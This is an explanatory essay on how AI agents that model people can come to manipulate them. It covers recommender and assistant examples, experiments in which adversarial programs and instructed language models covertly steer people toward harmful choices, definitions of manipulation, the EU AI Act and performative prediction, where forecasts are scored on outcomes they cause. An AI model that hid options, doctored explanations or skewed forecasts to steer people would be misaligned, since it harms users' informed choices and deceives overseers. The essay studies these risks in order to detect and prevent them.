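# Manipulative prediction: how agents that model people can come to control them

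## Two ways to become less uncertain about a person

Manipulative prediction is the use of a model of a person to manipulate what that person does. The problem arises with machines that both forecast people's behavior and act on them, such as recommender systems, negotiation programs, phone assistants and household robots. Such a machine can improve its forecasts by learning more about how people behave, or by acting on them until they behave as it expects. Both methods increase the number of correct forecasts, so we can't tell from that number which one the machine used.

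### Agents that model other agents

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens. The objective is the quantity that training increases, usually the agent's expected total reward over the whole task. The partner is the person or program that the agent has to predict, even if they are opponents.

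*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction, such as the other agent's next action, its current goal, or the type of player it is. The function can be very crude. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move and uses those frequencies as the forecast.

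Psychologists use the term theory of mind for a richer ability, the understanding that others have beliefs and goals that may differ from one's own. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) gives the usual example, in which a person looks for an object that someone else moved while she was away. An observer who knows about the move still expects her to look in the old place. AI researchers have adopted the term and sometimes apply it to any agent that predicts others well. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of collaborating language-model agents, warns against this because an agent may coordinate better, or correctly predict what its partner is already doing, without attributing any mental state to the partner. That seems right, but an agent with no notion of beliefs may still predict a person well enough to steer them.

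Agents that work with people do need some model of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested this in a simple environment based on Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but when paired with a program that mimics human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that program. The pattern was the same but weaker with real players, and the gains seemed to come from adapting to the person's play. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) likewise found that agents that explicitly represent others' intentions made better teammates for both humans and other programs.

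However, a narrow model does not generalize well. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports what happened when people played with the 2019 agents, including those trained with human play in mind. Even in the simplest kitchen, when a player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

### The commuter, in bits

Take an assistant on a phone that forecasts each morning whether a commuter will go by bus or by train. So far she has taken each on half of the days, and the assistant knows nothing else about her. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the surprise that a forecaster should expect on average. For two options, one of which has probability p,

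H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It is 0 when the forecast is certain.

Now the assistant starts to take the weather into account, while the commuter travels exactly as she did before. On wet days, which make up half the year, she takes the bus nine times in ten, and on dry days she takes the train nine times in ten. Given the weather, the more likely choice carries 0.15 bits of surprise and the other carries 3.32, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits.

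Suppose instead that she looks up departures in the same app, and the assistant stops showing her the train times. She now takes the bus on 99 days in 100, wet or dry, so the entropy drops to 0.08 bits. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* that with two options, entropy and the chance of a wrong guess rise and fall together, so the ranking does not depend on which measure we use. The assistant that knows nothing is wrong on 50 days in 100, the one that watches the weather is wrong on 10, and the one that hides the train times is wrong on 1.

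Hiding the timetable does much better by that score. But on about 49 days in 100, it also puts the commuter on a bus when she would otherwise have taken a train, and the figure of 0.08 bits does not reflect this.

From here on, learning means reducing uncertainty by improving the model without changing the partner's behaviour. Steering means changing that behaviour so that forecasts come true or the agent's reward rises. If the commuter's exceptions depend on nothing the assistant can observe, no amount of data will reduce its uncertainty below 0.47 bits, but steering changes the behaviour that sets this limit. Telling the two apart in practice requires comparing what she did with what she would have done if the assistant had left her alone.

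Not every change in her behaviour is harmful. An assistant that truthfully told her the trains were on strike would also lead her to take the bus, and its forecasts would improve just as much. Hiding the timetable is wrong because of how the change came about and whom it served. A definition of manipulation has to cover both, since a measure of uncertainty does not.

### Forecasts that serve the partner

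In most work on partner models, the agent uses its forecast to decide how to adapt. Carrying a table is a standard example. In *Estimating Human Intent for Physical Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (2017), 20 pairs of people carried a table-like board through a series of tasks, with one person leading and the other following. A tablet showed only the leader where to go, so the follower had to work out the destination from the leader, as a robot follower would have to. *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects* (2020) lists motion, force, posture and speech as clues the robot might use.

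A service robot in *Anticipating Human Behavior for Safe Navigation and Efficient Collaborative Manipulation* (2024) does a simple version of this. It grips one end of a table and anticipates that the person at the other end is about to lift. It then switches its arms to a mode in which they bear the weight but yield when the person moves the table, and its base rolls in proportion to how far the arms have shifted. The robot uses the forecast to adjust its own behavior, and the person still decides where the table goes.

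An agent can also cooperate by making itself easy to predict. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulated two agents in a small maze who had to press the same button together, either red or blue. Only the leader knew which. The follower initially considered the two equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The leader could reach the button in three moves through a central corridor, but the corridor led to both colours, so the leader's first moves revealed little about the goal. If it took five moves around the edge instead, its direction revealed the goal early. The leader was willing to take the longer route to help the follower infer the goal. It was acting to change its partner's beliefs, but the belief it produced was true and the two agents shared the goal.

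Current language-model agents also do cooperative modelling, with uneven results. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula et al., 2026) describes an Overcooked player that keeps a probability for each job its partner may be doing. It starts from how often the partner has done each job before. It then multiplies each probability by how likely someone doing that job would have been to make the moves it has just seen, and rescales the results to add up to one. It has no access to the partner's policy, so it uses its own instead. When the partner makes a move that is very unlikely under the current estimate, the agent can drop its plan and choose a job that complements the partner's new one.

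This last step matters because a correct estimate helps only if the agent acts on it. Goel and colleagues measured how often an agent knew what its partner was doing but continued with a job that did not fit. With their method, this happened much less often. Simpler rules for when to replan could earn a similar reward, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often as their method.

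### What exploitation needs

Exploitation is steering that raises the agent's payoff at the partner's expense. It has a long history in game-playing programs. Albrecht and Stone recall that chess programs used to plan against a faultless opponent, until researchers saw that real players have biases and limited time to compute, and that a program could do better by accounting for these limits. Exploitation requires a good enough model of the partner, some means of acting on the partner, and an objective that rewards the result.

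The evidence so far suggests that the model doesn't have to be very good. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on the choices of 484 people. These people had repeatedly chosen between two squares on a screen, sometimes earning a reward. A second program, the adversary, then practised against the network until it could make the network prefer one of the squares. With 157 new human players, the adversary brought the share of choices for the target square to 70%, compared with 50% for an even split. The networks they tried as models of human players had between three and ten cells.

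But the model has to fit the partner. The adversary trained for humans reached 76.4% against the network it had practised on, somewhat more than against people, and only 55.2% against a standard learning algorithm. An adversary trained to steer that algorithm reached only 58.1% against the model of human players.

Language models may be worse at inferring what others believe than their fluency suggests. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose exact beliefs the experimenters could read. When given its opponent's true beliefs, the model chose the best available action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without them. When it had to infer those beliefs from the history of play, its reported estimates had a larger error than a constant guess of 50%. This suggests that the model is better at using knowledge about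 an opponent than at acquiring it, though the samples are small and later models may do better.

A forecaster whose output reaches nobody cannot steer people, but even a very limited way of acting on them can be enough. Dezfouli and colleagues required their adversary to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it could choose only when to place them. It tended to place rewards on the non-target square when the player was unlikely to pick it, so that the player would not see them. In another of their experiments, people had to press a key at one symbol and hold back at a rarer one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and did not receive the person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, a modest increase over the 9.5 they made with a random order.

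*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants on how an AI assistant's objective affects people's decisions. In financial decisions, 35.8% of people with a neutral assistant shifted towards harmful options, compared with 62.3% of those whose assistant had a manipulative objective. In emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict, the shares were 12.8% and 42.3%. A third assistant, which had a manipulative objective and established psychological strategies to draw on, was no more effective than the second.

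### One model, two uses

Dezfouli and colleagues also used a single model of human players for two purposes. In their trust game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can pass any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the trustee can return any part of the tripled amount. The researchers trained a model of how investors respond, using the play of 232 people who had faced random repayments. They then trained two trustees against that model, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal. With new human investors, the first trustee earned significantly more than a random trustee, and the second left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings.

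The trustee that maximised its own earnings began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair trustee also began with generous repayments when investments were low, because it could even out the earnings only if people invested enough. Both trustees steered people, but only the first exploited them. An observer could not have told the two trustees apart by examining the model they shared or by seeing generous repayments in the opening rounds.

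In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) found much the same with people who take advice. Their participants judged, for instance, whether a defendant would reoffend, and saw an AI's recommendation and a chart of how much each feature had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained models to predict people's final decisions, with accuracies between 0.65 and 0.79 depending on the task, and then searched for charts that would push people towards a chosen answer.

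When the chosen answers disadvantaged a particular group, decisions became less fair on at least one measure in all four tasks, though the effect was only marginally significant in one. When the chosen answers were the ones most likely to be correct, accuracy rose significantly in three tasks; in the fourth, people were already right more than 80% of the time. In both cases, participants rated the altered charts as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than genuine ones.

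Even the charts that helped people decide better did not give the AI's real reasons. The search began from random numbers, and its only tie to the AI was that the contributions should add up in favour of the AI's recommendation. Without criteria for manipulation, it is hard to say whether this counts, and the better decisions do not settle the question.

In the hide-and-seek game of Xie and colleagues, the seeker scores by matching the opponent's action and the hider scores by avoiding it, so the same forecast leads them to act in opposite ways. Strouse and colleagues get a similar reversal by changing the sign of one number in the training objective. The agent learns to act in ways that reveal its goal to an observer if the number is positive, and to hide its goal if it is negative. A designer or auditor who examines only how well an agent predicts people will therefore miss what the agent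 can do to them and what its objective rewards, which determine how it uses its predictions.

The first step is to decide which influence counts as manipulation, because otherwise there is nothing definite to look for. The second is to find out whether a given objective rewards steering. The objective might be a score for forecasts, a reward for a predictable world, an estimate of what people want, or a payoff that depends on how others learn. It makes sense only after that to choose an objective and an environment that discourage steering, and to test the resulting agent.

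## Deciding which influence counts as manipulation

Any agent that acts near people influences them, and researchers have proposed several criteria for when that influence counts as manipulation. Four cases help compare these criteria.

In the first of four cases, a teaching program gives a pupil a few maths exercises every evening, starting with ones he can already do, until he practises without a reminder. The program earns reward when his test scores rise. In the second, a navigation app sends some drivers down a road that takes them two minutes longer, so that no jam forms on the main road and the average journey gets shorter. The app's help page explains this, but few drivers have read it, and the map doesn't mark the slower routes. In the third, a campaign's chatbot tells a resident who runs it and what it is for, then changes her mind by giving her true reasons to support a new bus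 lane. In the fourth, the phone assistant hides the train times from the commuter.

Most people would accept the teaching program and the chatbot but object to the assistant. The app is harder to judge because it helps drivers as a group but slows some of them down without telling them so during the drive. A good criterion should classify the three clear cases correctly and provide a sensible basis for judging the app.

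### Incentive and intent

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts as if it intends to influence them, whether the influence is hidden, and whether the influence is harmful. The paper focuses on systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

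On their account, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. One way to look for such an incentive is to draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path from a decision to the reward runs through a person's behaviour, the system has an incentive to control that behaviour. For the assistant, the path runs from the times on the screen to the commuter's choice, and from there to the score for a correct forecast.

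Such a path exists in all four cases. The teaching program gains from the pupil's new habit and the chatbot from the resident's change of mind, so this criterion wrongly counts both as manipulation. It can also miss real manipulation. A language model may pick up guilt trips from the novels and web pages it learned to imitate, without any reward for their effect on readers. And a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training to learn how. Incentives are still worth finding, since removing one can stop a system from learning to manipulate.

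Intent is a stricter condition. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind like ours. They also cite Ashton's definition, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. This rules out accidents, such as the assistant hiding the train times once while trying out actions at random.

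Testing for intent is difficult when nobody can read the system's plans. Carroll and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from Kenton and others, who roughly define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. We could retrain the assistant in a simulation where hiding the train times no longer affects the commuter but exaggerating delays does. If it switches to exaggerating delays, we have good evidence that it hid the times in order to affect her.

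However, the teaching program and the chatbot would both pass the same test for intent. Some researchers accept this and call all intentional influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that a program for choosing maths exercises would be useless if it did not influence pupils, and that people can ask for such influence. Their objection seems to show that intent alone is not enough to define manipulation. But a definition without intent would count a single unlucky action during training as manipulation, so intent probably has to be part of the definition.

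Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that manipulation requires no more intent than having an aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. This standard fits trained systems better than one that requires a full plan to manipulate, because the assistant pursues correct forecasts and nothing in its objective limits how it achieves them.

### Hidden influence and harm

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Covertness matters because people can't consent to influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion when the person knows about it but doesn't agree.

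This criterion classifies the chatbot and the assistant correctly, but it wrongly counts the teaching program as manipulative, because the pupil doesn't know how it orders the exercises. Most drivers know just as little about the app. People may not know how a system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which of these matters. Surveys don't settle the question either, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

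Manipulation can also be overt. An app may use guilt to keep a user from leaving, and she may recognise the tactic and give in anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for European law, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against linking the two very closely.

Harm has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the outcome. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By this definition, the teaching program clearly does no harm. But if the bus is as quick and cheap as the train, the assistant doesn't harm the commuter either, so the criterion misses the clearest of the four cases. The chatbot counts as harmful if the new bus lane happens to slow the resident's own drive. The app harms every driver who loses two minutes,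 at least on that trip.

One reply is that overriding someone's judgement is itself a harm. Changing the default on an organ donor form affects how many people register, partly because choosing the other option takes effort, and some would object to this even if it saves lives. On this view, the assistant harms the commuter however good the bus is. But then we can't say which influences are harmful until we know which ones override a person's judgement, and we were supposed to learn that from a definition of manipulation.

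### Bypassed reasoning and deliberate concealment

Many philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A survey by Noggle, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, lists this view alongside accounts of manipulation as trickery and as pressure. On the bypassing view, the chatbot doesn't seem manipulative, since it offers reasons that the resident can weigh. The teaching program seems more manipulative, because it builds a habit through repetition and easy successes, with little argument. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body raise a similar difficulty, because they may give smokers no new information yet don't seem clearly manipulative.

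The assistant is a bigger problem for this account. The commuter sees buses and no trains, so she sensibly takes a bus. Her reasoning is fine, but the assistant has changed the information she bases it on.

*An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) proposes game characters that influence one another in this way. Each character models what the others believe and want, then chooses what to tell them so that their own planning produces the result it wants, whether or not that result is good for them. In the paper's example, an officer, Aisha, wants to recover an object that she hid in another squad's quarters. She tells her commander that an approaching enemy squad includes a spirit, and that a ritual from a certain book would work against it. She doesn't mention that this information comes from an unreliable source. Her past reports were accurate, so the commander trusts her.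 The manipulation works because the commander then reasons well, comparing several plans before setting off to fetch the book.

The trickery account does better here, since both Aisha and the assistant leave a false impression. The account also has to cover true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

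Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, try to make the definition exact. For them, a manipulator deliberately uses another agent as a means to an end and makes sure to conceal this from the victim. Let Dᵢφ mean that agent i deliberately brings about φ, Eⱼφ that agent j's actions lead to φ, and Kⱼφ that j knows φ. Leaving aside whatever else i may be bringing about at the same time, the basic form is

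Dᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼDᵢEⱼφ).

In words, i deliberately ensures both that j's actions lead to φ and that j doesn't know i is deliberately causing this. A second form, with ¬Eⱼφ in place of Eⱼφ, covers preventing an action. This form fits the assistant if φ stands for the commuter taking a train. In coercion, the victim does know that the influence is deliberate, as when a robber threatens someone with a gun.

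The operator D excludes side effects. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, a man deliberately crashes a car for the insurance money and kills someone on the road, but he does not kill them deliberately.

Under this definition, the teaching program, the chatbot and the app are not manipulative, because none of them sets out to conceal what it is doing. The assistant is manipulative only if it also aims to keep the commuter ignorant. A program that learned to hide train times because its forecasts then came true may have no such aim, since the forecasts depend only on her not knowing the times. The definition would then exclude the one system most people object to. The logic also assumes that agents know everything they deliberately bring about, which is plausible for a human schemer but hard to establish for a neural network. Finally, the definition has no condition about whom the influence serves,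 so a friend who lures someone to a surprise party counts as a manipulator.

Hiding options might also look like coercion. Carroll and colleagues cite Wood's definition, under which coercion reduces a person's acceptable choices to one, and they suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power by hiding results from people who depend on it. The commuter's case seems to be manipulation instead, because it depends on secrecy. If she knew about the missing trains, she could look them up elsewhere, whereas knowing about the gun doesn't help a robber's victim.

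### Whether the effect survives disclosure

These failures suggest a working criterion under which steering is manipulation if the system adapts its behaviour to produce the effect, and the effect depends on the person not knowing what the system is doing or why. The system doesn't have to conceal anything on purpose. Harm is relevant only to how serious the manipulation is.

We can apply the criterion by telling people what the system does and seeing what they do next. A pupil who learns how the program orders his exercises can go on practising, and the resident knew from the start what the chatbot wanted. The commuter, once told, would look up the trains. For the app, the answer depends on whether most drivers keep to the slower road when the screen shows how much longer it takes and why the app suggests it. If most of them switch, the app relies on their ignorance, however good its purpose.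 The criterion misses guilt trips that work even on people who recognise them, so a builder has to check for open pressure separately.

The same considerations separate cooperative from manipulative uses of a partner model.

| | Cooperative modelling | Manipulative modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model used for? | Adapting to the partner, or telling them something true and useful | Finding what will move the partner towards a result the agent favours |
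| Who gains? | The partner, often along with the agent | Usually the agent or its operator, sometimes the partner too |
| Could the partner know and object? | Yes | Only by discovering what the agent left out |
| Do the partner's options shrink? | No, unless the partner agreed | Often, and the partner may not notice |
| Does the effect survive disclosure? | Mostly | Mostly not |

The same system can look cooperative by one test and manipulative by another. The charts that Li and Yin altered to make people's decisions more accurate look cooperative if we ask only who gained. But the participants couldn't know that the charts didn't show the AI's real reasons, so they had no chance to object. If they would have ignored the charts once they knew, then showing them the charts was manipulation, even though the result was good.

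In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) measured how much disclosure can reduce a language model's hidden influence. They had 488 people ask for advice from a model instructed to steer each person towards a harmful aim without revealing it. Someone who asked about managing money, for example, might be nudged towards high-risk decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100. Those with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points in the direction the model was pushing. Those who received a warning after the third reply, and labels naming the model's tactics and hidden incentives, moved 3.3 points.

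So most of the effect disappeared, as the criterion predicts for manipulation. But no group received the same warnings about an honest adviser. If such warnings make people distrust any advice, they would also reduce honest influence, and the result would be weaker evidence of manipulation than it appears.

The experiment also shows why it is risky to judge manipulation from transcripts. The labels came from the model's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Benchmarks that score manipulation from text have the same problem.

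### The missing baseline

Judging manipulation by either harm or disclosure involves comparing what a person did with what she would have done otherwise. The objection is that this comparison has no neutral baseline, because every app has to put something at the top of the screen and people change their habits even without an app.

One approach uses the person's initial state as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues criticise work by Zhu and others that treats any significant change in preference as manipulation. People change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

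Carroll and other colleagues had earlier proposed estimating "natural shifts", meaning how users' preferences would change without the recommender. This requires choosing what would replace the recommender, which could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Natural shifts aren't always desirable either. If users would become more polarised on their own, a recommender that polarised them to the same degree would look harmless.

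Farquhar and others limit the comparison to what they call the delicate state, the aspects of a person that the agent should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. The designer still has to decide which aspects to include and how they would naturally change. Training penalties on influence have the same problem, because they require a baseline to measure changes against.

Another option is to ask people. A platform could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues find this promising because it relies on what users say they want, though they note that a platform's interests can conflict with those wishes. Approval after the fact is weaker evidence, since the influence that changed someone's habits may also have changed their view of those habits.

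The objection shows that no baseline is free of value judgements, but comparisons can still be informative. Suppose an app shows train times to a randomly chosen half of a group of commuters and not to the rest. The difference in how many take the bus is the same whichever version of the app we regard as normal. We then have to judge which version the commuters were entitled to expect. That is easy for an app that claims to list departures, but much harder for a social media feed, because nobody has promised its users a particular order.

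Disclosure avoids part of the problem, because we compare the person with herself when she is better informed. But someone must still choose what to tell her and how, and a notice that warns her of manipulation also influences her.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

*Article 5* of the EU AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only when the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. A separate provision covers systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting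 vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

The article uses most of the criteria above and requires several of them at once. Subliminal techniques are covert by definition. One example in the European Commission's guidelines, reported by the European Audiovisual Observatory, is a video with images that flash by too quickly for viewers to notice consciously. The word "purposefully" makes intent a criterion, but only for the technique, since the distortion can be an effect without being the objective. The condition about informed decisions resembles the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning, though it also fits cases like the commuter's, where information is missing. The article also requires a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, but it doesn't specify the baseline for that comparison.

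The EU AI Act doesn't mention incentives, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* recommends considering them, along with intent and covertness, when deciding whether a technique is purposefully manipulative.

Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the prohibitions should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. It adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

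The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, authorities must assess each case individually, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, about a year after the prohibitions began to apply, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added prohibitions on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but left the wording on manipulation unchanged.

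For a builder, the harm condition matters most. The assistant that hides train times impairs the commuter's ability to make an informed decision and changes what they do, but having to take the bus is hardly a significant harm, so Article 5 probably doesn't prohibit the assistant. A loan app that hid affordable offers from people in debt would be much closer to being prohibited, even if it had learned to do so in the same way.

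## Forecasts scored on outcomes they can change

Whether a system learns to manipulate people depends largely on what its training rewards. The simplest objective to examine is a score for correct forecasts. If people see the program's forecasts or act on them, the program partly causes the outcomes that decide its score, even though nobody asked it to influence anyone.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in the 1950s that a public forecast can still come true, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Suppose the forecast and the outcome it causes are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. If we plot the outcome against the forecast,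 the curve runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it has to meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. But several forecasts might each come true, and the proof doesn't show that any of them would be good for the people concerned.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if making it helps cause the outcome, and self-negating if making it helps prevent the outcome. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and therefore puts it at the top of the page, she becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers choose that road and fill it.

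### Performative risk

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the way people behave once the model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a single case z, its performative risk is the average loss over the cases that its own deployment brings about:

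PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour, whatever people have experienced before. This assumption describes habits poorly, and later versions of the theory let behaviour also depend on the past.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

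Here φ is the model in use today, D(φ) is how people behave under it, and θ is a model that might replace it. Risk(θ, D) is the new model's average loss on behaviour D. The equation holds because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. Learning lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's loss if people kept behaving as they do now. The bracketed term is the change in loss that comes from people reacting to the new model, and it can be lowered by steering them. How far it can fall depends on the forecaster's influence over people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure as performative power.

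Take a commuter who goes by bus with probability 0.6 and otherwise by train. Count the bus as 1 and the train as 0, and let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast and what she does. If the forecast is p and her true probability is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

On the right, q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable she is, and (p − q)² measures how far the forecast is from her true probability. Today's model gives the honest forecast of 0.6, which doesn't change her behaviour. The new model shows her its forecast of 0.95 as a prompt to take the bus, which raises her probability of taking it to 0.95.

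| Forecast | Her probability of taking the bus | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.6, if she had carried on as before | 0.3625 |
| 0.95 | 0.95, after the prompt | 0.0475 |

The bracket for the new model is 0.0475 − 0.3625, or −0.315. The model's forecast of 0.95 is a much worse description than 0.6 of the commuter before anyone prompted her, but its performative risk is about a fifth of the honest model's.

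Even if the prompt raised her probability only to 0.75, the forecast of 0.95 would be clearly wrong, but its expected loss would be 0.2275, still less than the honest forecast's 0.24.

The same score can also penalise a forecast that leads to someone being helped. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes American school districts that forecast which pupils will graduate and help those whose chances look poor. Suppose a school helps every pupil with a forecast below 0.4, and that help would raise one boy's chance from 0.3 to 0.6. If the forecast is 0.3, he gets help, the forecast becomes too low, and its expected loss is 0.33. If the forecast is 0.4, he gets no help and the expected loss is only 0.22. A program trained to minimise this loss therefore has an incentive to overstate the chances of a pupil who needs help.

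The sign of the bracket doesn't show whether the influence is good or bad. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. The better the system works, the more often its forecasts turn out wrong, which is what everyone wants. A negative bracket shows only that the objective rewards a change in behaviour.

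### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on people's recent behavior. The model's predictions still influence people, but retraining doesn't select for the influence that would most improve the model's score. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, with a commuter and illustrative numbers, shows how retraining differs from optimizing for that influence.

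If the forecast is always 50%, she takes the bus on 70% of wet days and 30% of dry days. For every 10 points that the forecast moves away from 50%, the share of days she takes the bus moves 2 points in the same direction. A model trained on her old behaviour forecasts a 70% chance of the bus on wet days. She sees this and starts taking the bus on 74% of them. After retraining, the model forecasts 74%, and she takes the bus on 74.8% of wet days. With further retraining, the forecast and her behaviour both settle at 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the behaviour it produces.

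The performatively optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest performative risk, forecasts an 83% chance that she will take the bus on a wet day. She then takes it on only about 77% of wet days. Despite the exaggeration, the model's loss is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes her more predictable.

In this example the gap is small. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a limited change in behaviour. Retraining converges to a stable model under somewhat stricter conditions, but may never settle without them. These results are most reassuring where people respond only mildly to forecasts, and offer little reassurance about a prompt that moves someone from 0.6 to 0.95.

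We can check whether a model is stable using only data gathered while that model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts them. Finding the optimal model is harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it requires knowing how people would respond to other models. That generally means trying those models out or having a good simulation of the response. Whether training can find the optimal model therefore depends largely on whether it includes such trials.

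### Would a strong predictor choose to steer?

Some writers on AI safety have argued that a strong enough predictor would steer people without any trials, because it would understand its own situation. *Predictors as Agents*, a post on an AI safety forum, imagines a program that learns to predict what a camera in an AI lab will show. The researchers read its predictions and act on them. A powerful predictor would recognize this, and to be accurate it would need a forecast that stays true after people have read it. If several forecasts qualify, the post argues, the program would output the one that scores best.

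Suppose Alice and Bob work in the lab and distrust each other. If the program predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob reads this and spreads rumours about her, which leads her to denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either forecast would come true, so the program would pick whichever course of events is easier to predict. The post suggests that, at the extreme, the program might find a speech that makes anyone who hears it behave in some very predictable way.

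The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the program gives the quarrel a probability of 70% and the reconciliation 30%, and events follow whichever forecast it happens to produce. The quarrel then occurs 70% of the time. Training adjusts the program to match what occurs, so the probability stays at 70%, perhaps with some drift, even if the reconciliation would be easier to predict in detail. The program gets better at describing quarrels but does not produce fewer of them. The author now expects such a program to favour self-fulfilling forecasts that are simple to learn, which may still look odd, but not to search for the ones that score best.

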